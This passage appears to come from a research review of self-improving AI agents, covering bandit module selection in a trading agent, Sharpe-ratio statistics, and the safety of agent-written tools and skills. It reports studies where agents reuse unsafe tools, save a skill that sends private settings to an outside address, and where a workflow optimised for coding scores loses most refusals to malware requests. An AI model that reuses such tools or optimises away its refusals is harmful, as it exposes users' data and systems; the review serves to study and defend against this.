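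AEL would benefit from such a cut-off. The planner it wrote at episode 120 had only 20 training episodes before the bandit stopped learning. It is also unclear how the frozen bandit picks modules. If it still draws from the curves, a little-used module keeps its high chance of being picked for the whole test, however badly it does. If it always picks the module with the highest average, one with three lucky hours could make every decision.

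*Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (Zheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) proposes screening new arms before they compete fully with the old ones. Its algorithm uses each new arm a set number of times and drops it if even an optimistic estimate of its average is below a cautious estimate for the best old arm. This saves trials in simulations, but the screening trials are still real decisions. With the algorithm's tuning parameter N set to 10,000, it would typically take 207 uses to drop a module that averages 0.2 when the best old one averages 0.49. A busy website collects that many uses in minutes, but AEL's training ends before a module could be used that often.

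### Bandits that limit losses

Several bandit algorithms consider risk when choosing an arm. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) describes versions of Thompson sampling that use the variance of an arm's rewards as well as their average. Others rely on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) disallows any arm whose CVaR exceeds a set limit.

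These methods help only if the harness records losses at full size. On AEL's scale from 0 to 1, the module with the rare disaster has a variance of only 0.003, and its worst 5% of decisions average 0.44, which looks harmless. In money, under the same assumptions as before, its worst 5% of decisions lose an average of 3.9%, and any sensible limit would rule it out. The limit still requires data, because after 17 uses the worst 5% is less than one decision.

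Conservative bandits instead protect the total reward. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps a budget that grows when it uses the default arm. It tries another arm only if the budget would stay positive under a pessimistic estimate of that arm's reward.

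Suppose the default is an old module that averages 0.49 and the agent must keep 90% of that. Each default decision adds 0.049 to the budget. A new module could earn as little as zero, which would use up 0.441, so the agent needs nine default decisions for each trial. In 140 episodes, new code could make at most 14 decisions, and the pessimistic estimate would still be zero at the end. This is much safer than giving new code a 38% chance from the start, but the agent would learn very little.

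The form of the constraint also matters. In the original version, it applies to the expected total reward, so past gains can offset a large loss today. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives, and names investment as a use. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay near the default's in every episode. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) considers a looser rule that checks the total only at set times, such as every few days when a manager looks at the results.

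*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to the family of algorithms that includes LinUCB. It assumes at first that the company knows how well its default works because it has used that default for a long time. AEL's original policies were each used only a few dozen times, so a builder would need to run the default much longer before relying on it as a baseline.

Russo and colleagues suggest a simpler floor, which allows only arms whose expected reward is above some minimum. With AEL's settings, a minimum of 0.45 would allow a new module at first, because Beta(1,1) has a mean of 0.5. But if the module's first reward were 0.2, its mean would fall to 0.4 and the bandit would never choose it again.

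A trading agent can also give new code only part of the money. Wu and colleagues mention that internet companies usually test a change on a small share of their visitors. Similarly, a harness could let a new planner manage 5% of the portfolio while an old one manages the rest. A 20% loss on that 5% would cost the whole portfolio 1%, and the return on it would provide as much information as if the new planner managed everything.

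### When the reward leaves out part of the goal

More data cannot correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, prove a version of this for Thompson sampling. They split the true reward into a part that the learner observes and a part that it never does. Over T decisions, the expected regret is at most

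β√(T·Γ) + T·Δ.

In the first term, Γ measures how much uncertainty about the observed part the learner encounters, and β is a constant unrelated to the Beta curves. If Γ levels off, this term grows more and more slowly. The second term grows with every decision, and its Δ is the average gap between the truly best option and the one the method would pick if it knew the observed part completely.

They study a language model that writes a program and its own tests, reads the test results and tries again. They treat this loop as an approximate form of Thompson sampling. The observed reward is the share of the model's own tests that the program passes, and the hidden part is whether the program does what the user wanted. They estimated Δ by comparing the final success rate with the rate when the model received the correct tests.

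The gap was 31 percentage points on BigCodeBenchHard, a set of difficult tasks that use many software libraries, and 16 points on a set of quantum-computing tasks. It was about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and close to zero on LeetCode puzzles, which usually include sample inputs and outputs. When Menet and colleagues added such examples to the quantum tasks, the improvement over ten rounds rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

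The theorem assumes that the hidden part is independent of the observed part. That assumption is doubtful for code, since a program that passes more tests is usually closer to what the user wanted. Even without the assumption, a learner that never receives information about a loss cannot learn to avoid it.

AEL's reward leaves out trading costs, which Xu and colleagues estimate only after the runs are over. A module that trades constantly therefore gets the same reward as one that earns the same return before costs with few trades. If this leads the bandit to choose a module that is 0.02 worse per decision after costs, the total loss is 2.8 over 140 episodes and 200 over 10,000. Longer training would only make the bandit pick that module more consistently. AEL could fix this by subtracting trading costs from each return before updating the bandit, since it already records how the portfolio's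 weights change from hour to hour.

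## Whether self-written modules improve results

AEL did best when the model could write retrieval policies but not planners. The new retrieval policies may not have caused the improvement, because the versions that Xu and colleagues compared differ in other ways. The portfolio test also covers only seven days of trading, which is too short to tell skill from luck.

### Portfolio results

Xu and colleagues ran each version of AEL with five random seeds and averaged the Sharpe ratios for the test period. The two simple rules at the bottom of the table involve no randomness.

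| Version or rule | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| AEL, default | 2.13 | 0.47 |
| Without reflection | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| One fixed retrieval policy, with reflection | 1.44 | 0.71 |
| No memory or reflection | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Default plus self-written planners | 0.41 | not reported |
| Momentum rule | 1.44 | none |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | none |

The momentum rule gives more weight to shares with stronger recent trends and never calls a language model. It beat the HyperAgent baseline and the five other self-improving agents that Xu and colleagues adapted for the test. The best of those five was EvoTool, which evolves its choice of tools and averaged 1.37.

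Removing reflection removes both the explanations in the planner's prompt and the requests for new retrieval policies. No version turns off only the new code while keeping the bandit and the explanations. The fixed-policy version comes closest, but it also lacks the bandit. The gap between 2.13 and 1.68 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the self-written policies. The trigger for writing them was strict, so some runs may not have added any. Xu and colleagues do not report how many each run added.

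The result for planners has a similar problem. The default version has one fixed planner, while turning on planner evolution makes the bandit choose among six human-written planners and also lets the model add its own. Xu and colleagues blame the fall to 0.41 on splitting too few episodes (208) across too many planners (six). They give the same reason for the fall to 0.43 when a bandit chose tools separately for each share, which creates 120 options.

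That explanation is plausible, because the 140 training episodes give each planner only about 23 uses, far too few for a reliable comparison. But bad code would also lower the Sharpe ratio, and the one planner shown in the paper has a faulty reversal rule. Running the system with only the six human-written planners would separate the two causes.

Other comparisons suggest that these averages are unstable. AEL begins with a 15-episode warm-up, during which it makes decisions without learning. Removing the warm-up cut the Sharpe ratio to 1.25, a bigger drop than removing reflection caused. Xu and colleagues say that noisy early rewards permanently corrupted the bandit's estimates. But 15 episodes give each of five policies only about three rewards, and later rewards should outweigh those.

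One finding reversed after Xu and colleagues fixed bugs in how AEL assigns credit to its modules. Before the fixes, removing the bandit that chooses tools cut the Sharpe ratio from 1.51 to 0.26. After the fixes, adding that bandit to the default version cut the ratio from 2.13 to 0.43. Xu and colleagues still suggest in an appendix that the earlier finding is likely to generalise.

### Support tickets

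The gains on support tickets are much clearer. Reflection raised accuracy from 0.711 to 0.840 over five runs of 160 tickets, a gap of nearly six standard errors. The best of the earlier agents reached 0.557.

| Phase | Without reflection | AEL |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets include explicit error logs | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Users switch to shorthand | 0.590 | 0.775 |
| Some kinds of incident become much more common | 0.585 | 0.715 |
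| The text alone no longer identifies the destination | 0.685 | 0.885 |

It isn't clear whether a language model wrote a new retrieval policy in this experiment. Xu and colleagues report 891 model calls of eight tickets each. Running nine methods on 800 tickets each would take 900 calls for the predictions alone, so unless the program reused some answers, no calls were left for reflection or writing code. The new policy may have been written in advance, as it was in the larger scripted version of the experiment.

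The scripted version is the 1,200-ticket simulation that Xu and colleagues also used to study the timing of requests. In its last phase, when a ticket's text was no longer enough to get the answer right, accuracy was 0.206 without the new policy and 0.863 with it. Overall accuracy rose from 0.535 to 0.700, compared with 0.776 if the best policy for each ticket had been chosen in hindsight. Because the simulation makes no model calls, it shows how much the right policy can improve accuracy once the agent has it, but not how often a model would write that policy.

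### Newsgroup posts

The newsgroup experiment showed no gain. A simple program, again with no language model, assigned posts to 20 discussion groups by comparing each post with similar earlier ones. The main topics changed every 50 posts. Accuracy was 0.253 with an added policy that retrieved only posts from the current 50-post phase, and 0.254 without it.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a new retrieval policy helps only when different conditions call for different retrieval. They say that retrieving the ten most similar posts worked best in every phase of the newsgroup test, so a new policy had little to improve. But in their figures, other policies did better in two phases, by at most two percentage points. Unlike in the newsgroup test, every original policy lacked something essential in the last phase of the ticket test.

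This explanation fits both experiments, but Xu and colleagues do not show that the portfolio meets the condition. They could have shown this by reporting each retrieval policy's average reward separately for rising, falling and flat markets. Their abstract calls AEL "provably" harmless when the best policy is stable, but the paper contains no proof. With only five runs, the newsgroup test could not rule out a loss of about five percentage points.

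### What 28 hourly returns can show

The portfolio test has 28 hourly returns. Xu and colleagues count 1,008 hourly bars in a year, so they multiply the hourly Sharpe ratio by √1008 to get an annual figure.

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how uncertain such estimates are. If returns are independent, the standard error of an hourly Sharpe ratio s from n returns is approximately

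√((1 + s²/2)/n).

AEL's hourly ratio is only 0.067, so the s² term hardly matters and the standard error is about 1/√28. Converting to an annual figure gives √(1008/28), or 6.0. The 95% range around 2.13 therefore runs from about −10 to 14. A strategy with no skill would score at least 2.13 about 36% of the time. (Lo also shows that multiplying by a square root is not always a valid way to annualise, so even this range is approximate.)

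The gains were small. Xu and colleagues report the largest loss from a peak and the Calmar ratio, which is the annualised return divided by that loss. These figures imply that AEL gained about 0.4% over the seven-day test and the momentum rule about 0.3%. On a $10,000 portfolio, that is roughly $40 against $30, while ordinary market variation over the same period would be about $120.

Running more seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty about other days, because every seed uses the same 28 hours of prices. Xu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 1.72 to 2.54 for AEL, but it covers only the randomness of the agent. When only that randomness is counted, AEL's lead over the momentum rule is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. This suggests that AEL would beat the momentum rule again on the same seven days, but it provides almost no evidence about how AEL would do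 on others.

Comparing two strategies on the same prices removes some of the effect of luck, because the same price movements affect both. If their returns have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is about 6.0 × √(2(1 − ρ)). Even with a correlation of 0.99, this is 0.85, nearly twice the gap of 0.45 between AEL and the version without reflection. For such comparisons, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend a bootstrap. This method repeatedly resamples the recorded returns while preserving their order over short stretches, but with only 28 returns there would be very little to resample.

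If AEL's true Sharpe ratio were 2.13, a test would need to run for nearly 11 months before the result was two standard errors above zero. Showing that AEL was better than the momentum rule could take much longer.

### The authors' significance tests

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AEL's average over five seeds differs from those of nine alternatives, including other versions of AEL. The p-value was 0.38 against the version with memory but no reflection, 0.39 against EvoTool and 0.18 against the version with no memory. They state that four of the nine comparisons are significant at the 5% level, but their table shows three. Only the comparison with HyperAgent remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

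They regard AEL's consistency across seeds as the more robust finding. Its results varied significantly less than those of EvoTool and ExpeL, an agent that stores written lessons. But its variability did not differ significantly from that of the memory-only version either (p = 0.20).

Xu and colleagues attribute AEL's higher Sharpe ratio to smaller losses. Its returns were positive in about 47% of hours, about the same as the other agents, but its loss at the worst 5% of hours was 0.21%, compared with 0.36% for the agent without memory. The worst 5% of a 28-hour test is only one or two hours, so AEL may just have held less of a losing stock at one bad moment.

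### Trading costs

The 2.13 figure excludes trading costs. Xu and colleagues estimated the effect of those costs afterwards, from how much each method traded on average. A basis point here is a hundredth of a percent of the amount traded.

| Cost in basis points | AEL | Momentum rule | EvoTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

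AEL stays ahead, but its lead over the momentum rule falls from 0.69 to about 0.3. These estimates also omit the cost of model calls, which would matter for a small portfolio. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agent learned through reflection to avoid large, frequent trades because the market penalises them. The simulated market had no such penalty, so the agent could not have learned this from its rewards.

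Estimating transaction costs is more than many studies report doing. The review by Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs reported for only 47 of the 80 trading systems tested in a market or simulation, and testing on data later than the training data reported for only 50.

### Why the best of many backtests looks good

A longer test is still misleading if someone tries many strategies and reports only the best. If 100 strategies all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, their measured ratios will differ by chance, and the highest may look impressive. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, call this selection bias and correct for it using the number of strategies tried.

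For N independent strategies with no skill, the expected highest Sharpe ratio is approximately

S₀ = σ × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For N = 100, the calculation is

0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53.

With one year of data, σ is about 1, so the best of 100 worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.53. The expected ratio would be 1.13 with five years of data and about 15 with AEL's 28 hours.

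The deflated Sharpe ratio measures how far the winner exceeds this expected maximum:

DSR = Φ[(S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4)].

S is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The denominator adjusts for returns that are lopsided (γ₃) or have unusually frequent extremes (γ₄). Researchers usually want a DSR of at least 0.95. The DSR measures how surprising the Sharpe ratio would be if the strategy had no skill, not the probability that the strategy works.

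In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) to a search by a language model. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large American shares, and the system recorded every backtest on data from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. With 102 recorded trials, the highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone was 1.21. For daily returns over five years, the DSR formula reduces to roughly Φ[(1.69 − 1.21) × √5], which is 0.86. If this had been the only strategy tried, the DSR would have been above 0.999.

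Over the next four years, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and gained 4.7% in total, while holding the shares would have gained 40.8%. When Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, the best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

A low DSR does not prove that a strategy is worthless. Five shorter searches each found a strategy that made money in the later years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, and none had a DSR above 0.29. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to be two standard errors above zero. (Holding the shares had a ratio of 0.60 in the later years, so the five strategies may have added little anyway.)

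A high deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) does not rule out look-ahead leakage. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a DSR of 1.00, and it performed even better on the later data, where it still had that information.

Published results also tend to shrink in longer tests. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Gencay, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested published language-model strategies on more than 100 assets over two decades and found that the strategies' advantages declined substantially.

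AEL's default version also has a selection problem. Xu and colleagues say they left out self-written planners and tool selection because both lowered the Sharpe ratio in the test period, so the test results influenced the design. The default is also the best of nine versions in their main comparison of components. If all nine were equally good, and each version's five runs had a standard deviation of about 1, the best average would be expected to exceed the true value by about 0.7. The default's runs varied less than that, but the apparent benefit of reflection is only 0.45. Choosing the default on the 40 validation episodes, then running the test once, would have avoided this problem.

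### How MadEvolve checked for luck

*MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can write trading code that improves results in a simulator, given many more trials than AEL had. Several models rewrote parts of a Bitcoin strategy that makes one decision a minute. The program tested each candidate on all of 2024, about 527,000 minutes, and used the better ones as starting points for later edits. The final test used data from January to October 2025.

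| Code the models could change | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 | Profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.81 | 3.82 | $47,000 |
| Position sizes | 4.83 | 4.45 | $271,000 |
| Order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | $1,205,000 |
| Both | 6.51 | 5.11 | $473,000 |
| Both, plus the inputs to the price forecast | 8.85 | 5.65 | $724,000 |

Each of these searches tried between 743 and 1,059 programs. Depending on the model, only 8% to 40% of edits scored better than the program they started from. A harness that admitted every working program, as AEL does, would mostly add worse code.

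In early trials, programs could have any number of adjustable parameters, and the resulting strategies did well in 2024 but failed in 2025. Kvasiuk and colleagues therefore penalised programs with more than about 15 to 20 parameters.

To estimate the risk of p-hacking (finding a good result by trying many things), they imagined that each new program had the baseline's true profit plus random noise. They estimated the noise by dividing the baseline's 2024 profit, $82,600, by its Sharpe ratio, which gives about $17,200. The expected best of K such programs is then at most

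$82,600 + $17,200 × √(2 ln K).

They set K at 335, roughly the number of generations in the search that changed everything. This gives about $141,000, while the winning program earned $1.85 million in 2024. They calculated that its profit was 103 standard deviations above the baseline that year and 45 above it in 2025, and concluded that luck could not explain the improvement.

These figures greatly overstate the evidence because profit in dollars depends on how much the strategy trades. The winning program traded about 15 times as much as the baseline, which would make the random variation in its profit about 15 times larger. The Sharpe ratio largely avoids this problem. Applying the same formula to the 2024 Sharpe ratios gives a ceiling of about 8.2, and the winning program's ratio was 8.85. In 2025 the ratio rose from 3.82 to 5.65, or about 1.6 standard errors rather than 45.

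The improvement may still be real. The programs resemble one another, so luck would raise the best score by less than the formula allows. All four searches also improved the Sharpe ratio in 2025, although all four were tested on the same prices. Kvasiuk and colleagues compared each winner with a baseline scaled up to trade the same amount, and the winners earned 1.2 to 2.9 times as much in 2025. That comparison is much more convincing than the figure of 45 standard deviations.

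Testing on later data can't reveal a fault in the simulator, because the same fault affects both periods. The simulator fills an order completely whenever the price passes the order's limit. It also uses prices combined from several exchanges, so no one could have traded at exactly those prices. Kvasiuk and colleagues suspect that the combined data contain artificial patterns that make prices easier to predict, and they don't expect the results to carry over directly to a real exchange.

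Another of their experiments shows why builders need to test a new module with the rest of the agent. The models wrote new inputs for the price forecast, which roughly doubled its accuracy on the 2025 data. But the baseline strategy's 2025 profit fell from $47,000 to $28,000 when it used the new forecast, because its trade sizes and thresholds suited the old one. Once eight of these settings had been tuned on 2024 data, the strategy earned $160,000 with the new forecast and $103,000 with the old one. A bandit that compared the two forecasts without adjusting the settings would probably have rejected the better one.

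## Tool-using agents that write their own tools

Each of AEL's modules does one job, so a new planner makes the same kind of decision in every episode. Many other agents do more varied work with files, data and messages, and write small programs, called tools, as they need them. An agent may write a tool for one task and later reuse it in another where a mistake matters much more.

### Creating, storing and reusing a tool

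For *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues built an agent of this kind to test its safety. The language model divides a task into steps in one call, then carries out the steps in further calls by writing and running Python. If a step needs code that could be reused, the model writes it as a function with a header that gives its name, purpose, inputs, output and required libraries. The agent runs the function for the current step and stores it as a tool. On a later task, the prompt lists the relevant stored tools, and the model decides whether to call one or write something new.

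The header describes what the tool does, but not which inputs it has handled or what it assumes about them. The prompt also includes a promise of a reward for creating helpful tools and a request for general-purpose ones, but nothing about security.

A stored tool may have a flaw that its first task did not expose. In one test case, the agent first extracts an ordinary archive, a file that bundles other files together. An archive lists a path for each file inside it, and someone can write a path that leads outside the folder the user chose. A tool that follows every path would extract ordinary archives correctly, but would overwrite a file elsewhere on the computer if given an archive with such a path.

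Other tools contain no mistake but become unsafe when the task changes. In one pair of tasks, the agent first has to share a poster for a public event through a public link, then a draft financial report with the company's board. Reusing the tool from the first task would let anyone with the link read the report. In another pair, the agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

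The extraction tool would pass a smoke test with an ordinary archive. A property test could catch its flaw by including one bad path in the archive and checking that the tool writes nothing outside the chosen folder. But no test of the link-sharing tool's original job would reveal a fault, because a public link was the right choice for the poster.

### Twenty-five pairs of tasks

Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different kind of security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create a tool. The second was similar but involved a security risk. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the record of the second task, with examples of vulnerable code for comparison, and used it to judge whether the agent had acted safely. They also used it to attribute each failure to a flawed tool or to unsafe use of a sound one, such as skipping a security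 check between steps.

| Model | Unsafe overall | Flawed tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

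Nearly half of the unsafe outcomes involved a sound tool, so even a perfect check of each tool's code would have missed them.

The average is a poor guide to ordinary work, because every second task was designed to expose a weakness. The ranking of the models is also unreliable, because each model had only 25 tasks and the model ranked safest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge. The gap between the best and the worst model is only five tasks, and the margin of error on each model's rate is about 19 percentage points.

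The table has no results for agents that did the second task without a stored tool. Some agents would probably have written the same unsafe code from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that agents store and use unsafe tools, but not how much of the harm comes from reuse.

### A workflow chosen by its coding score

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent improves its workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows by changing their code and scoring the results. The search began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They kept the workflow with the best coding score.

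The original and final workflows then received 160 requests for malicious software. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% with the original workflow to 5.6% with the final one, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The final workflow makes three independent attempts at each problem, and a last step selects one of them. No part of the workflow looks dangerous, but the last step tended to select the more detailed answer. For one harmful request, it selected a program with working malicious communication over one that only printed messages to simulate it.

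A simple calculation gives a similar drop in refusals. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the last step always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 4.8% of the time and close to the measured 5.6%. Three attempts by the same model are probably not independent, though, so this may be only part of the explanation.

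The coding score could not reveal the problem, because every HumanEval task is harmless and refusing one never earns a point. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to consider safety to the last step, refusals rose only to 13.1%.

### What carries over to bandits

Neither experiment used a bandit. In the first, the language model decided whether to reuse a tool, and in the second, a tree search looked for the workflow with the best score. But a bandit that learns from a task-success score has the same problem, because that score does not measure harm outside the task.

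Suppose a bandit chooses between two tools for extracting archives and gets a reward of 1 whenever the requested files appear in the right folder. One archive in 20 is malicious. One tool extracts every archive, even when doing so overwrites a file elsewhere, and averages 1.0. The other rejects the malicious archives and averages 0.95. With enough tasks, the bandit will learn to choose the unsafe tool more often.

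This is worse than the rare trading loss discussed earlier because the harmful action raises the reward, whereas the trading loss lowered it a little. The harness could record every file that a tool writes and give zero reward for any write outside the folder. It should also give the careful tool full reward for refusing a malicious archive. Both changes require the builder to anticipate this kind of harm. Similarly, AEL's support-ticket reward would not fall if a retrieval policy exposed one customer's data while sending another's ticket to the right place.

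### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all eight of those models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the tool experiment with 11 newer models and 25 pairs of tasks. Its agent compared the second task in each pair with the description of each stored tool and offered the model the three closest matches.

The unsafe rate averaged 43%, ranging from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The average is lower than the earlier 65.5%, but the two are not strictly comparable because, in the newer measure, an outcome is unsafe only if the agent reused a stored tool. Liu and colleagues also report a rate of zero before the agents began to store tools, which follows from the definition because an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse one.

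They then added a warning to the prompt that self-written tools and downloaded code may be unsafe. For the ten models with results both before and after, the average fell from 43% to 35%. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 56% to 16%, two models did not change, and Kimi K2 got worse, from 40% to 52%. Most of these changes were three tasks or fewer, so only Gemini 3 Pro's improvement stands out clearly.

The warning worked much better on code from strangers. In a separate test, the agents found software projects online into which the researchers had inserted malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 86% of these projects without the warning and 3% with it. Its unsafe reuse of its own tools stayed at 40%, perhaps because the model treated its own earlier code as already checked.

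### Tools that give wrong answers

Besides security problems, a task score can miss stored tools that don't do their intended job. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Task Completion*. Their agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model as AEL, and worked through sessions of 11 tasks, such as decoding unfamiliar data formats or fitting curves. Some tasks needed a new tool, and later ones gave the agent a chance to reuse it. After the sessions, the researchers ran each saved tool on 10 to 22 new inputs for the same job.

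Of 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) got every new input wrong. Hand-written programs passed all the tests, so the tests were solvable. The automatic checks during the sessions graded only the answers to tasks, so nothing flagged the tools as faulty. The agents passed about a third of the graded tasks, roughly the same share as agents that wrote no tools. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, one session scored 95% even though its tool failed all 12 new inputs.

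Kaliyev and Maryanskyy explain that a tool can fit the one input the agent had when writing it and fail on everything else. A figure as extreme as 96.8% may also have other causes, such as tools that computed the right values but returned them in a form the tests didn't expect. The 222 tools are also not independent examples, because repeated runs often gave nearly the same results. Larger models may do much better, although the Sonnet case suggests that the problem is not limited to small ones.

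Running a tool on several new inputs before storing it would catch most of these failures. *Voyager*'s critic requires only one success, and a program that works once may still fail elsewhere.

### Checking tools when written and when reused

Shao and colleagues propose two checks. An automatic scan would look for security weaknesses before a new tool enters the store, and a language model would reassess the tool's safety before the agent uses it for a new task. The second check is meant for cases like the public link, where only the new task reveals the danger. They say they did not test this proposal.

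*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes tools to detect unsafe actions by other agents. On average, more than 20% of these tools had security weaknesses when first written. A separate auditing agent checks each tool before the system can reuse it and sends unsafe ones back for repair. Auditing cut the share of vulnerable tools from 44.8% to 8.2% for programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.9% to 1.9% for financial tasks with GPT-4o.

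These are large improvements, but a language model also judged which tools were vulnerable, so the auditor and the judge may have missed the same faults. The audit covers only the first of the two proposed checks.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing both. It studies skills, which are saved procedures, usually written as text instructions. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends private settings to an outside address whenever a developer saves work, and to keep it as the standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill, sending out the settings again.

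Their test had 25 sequences of 21 tasks. In each sequence, malicious and harmless tasks alternated in groups of three, and the last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session that kept only the saved skills. They tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the tasks in the new session, compared with 1.5% when the earlier tasks had all been harmless. This comparison, which was missing from the 25 pairs of tasks, shows that the saved skills caused most of the harm.

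SafeEvolve acts both when the agent writes a skill and when it reuses one. When the agent writes a skill, a critic gives it a risk score and marks unsafe passages, which another component can delete or narrow. If the repair fails, the original skill still enters the library with its risk score attached. At reuse, the system favors skills with high usefulness and low risk. Any harm during a task counts against every skill the agent retrieved for it, and the system retires a skill once the evidence against it reaches a threshold.

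The table gives results for one agent, OpenClaw, averaged over two learning methods. Each row covers 150 harmless tasks in new sessions.

| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness scores only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

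SafeEvolve reduced the number of tasks with harmful outcomes from 32 to six, but the agent also completed 19 fewer tasks. SafeEvolve-UP recovers most of that loss by accepting a repaired skill only if it still works on a few harmless examples. SecureClaw, an existing security add-on based on fixed rules, arguably did better than either version. It allowed seven harmful outcomes, one more than SafeEvolve, and the agent completed 29 more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills.

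Managing skills by usefulness alone also cut harm by more than half, perhaps because the unsafe skills were less useful too. A task score can therefore sometimes remove unsafe skills by accident, but it is not a dependable protection. Learning skills raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but raised harm on malicious tasks in 17.

Mao and colleagues also removed parts of SafeEvolve one at a time. Without the repairs made when skills are written, harmful outcomes rose from 6 to 11. Without retirement, they rose only to 8, and the completion rate recovered to 60.7%. The retirement rule therefore seems to cause most of the loss in usefulness, perhaps because it also counts harm against skills that didn't cause it but were retrieved for the same task.

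SafeEvolve's second check relies on a skill's earlier risk score and record. It does not assess whether the skill suits the new task, which the original proposal would do. A public-link tool with a perfect record on posters could therefore pass even if it is unsuitable for the new task.

### Bandits as choosers of revisions

*StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter test before it changes a skill. A language model revises the skill over many rounds. In each round, it can revise the skill directly, refine a separate draft over several rounds, or write several versions and compare them. Normally a language model chooses among these strategies after reading the skill's recent failures and the results of earlier revisions.

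Liu, Li and colleagues also let three bandit rules make that choice. A bandit got a reward of 1 if the revision replaced the current skill, 0.5 if the system saved it for a final comparison, and 0 otherwise. The skills were for Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the revisions. The four tests covered advanced mathematics, questions about document images, choosing what to click on websites, and editing spreadsheets.

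| Who chooses the strategy | Documents | Mathematics | Websites | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92.1 | 65.9 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Fixed rotation | 91.7 | 65.4 | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| Random choice | 91.1 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 52.5 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 91.9 | 55.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| UCB1 | 90.9 | 38.4 | 46.0 | 53.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 91.4 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| No revision | 47.9 | 29.4 | 46.1 | 40.0 |

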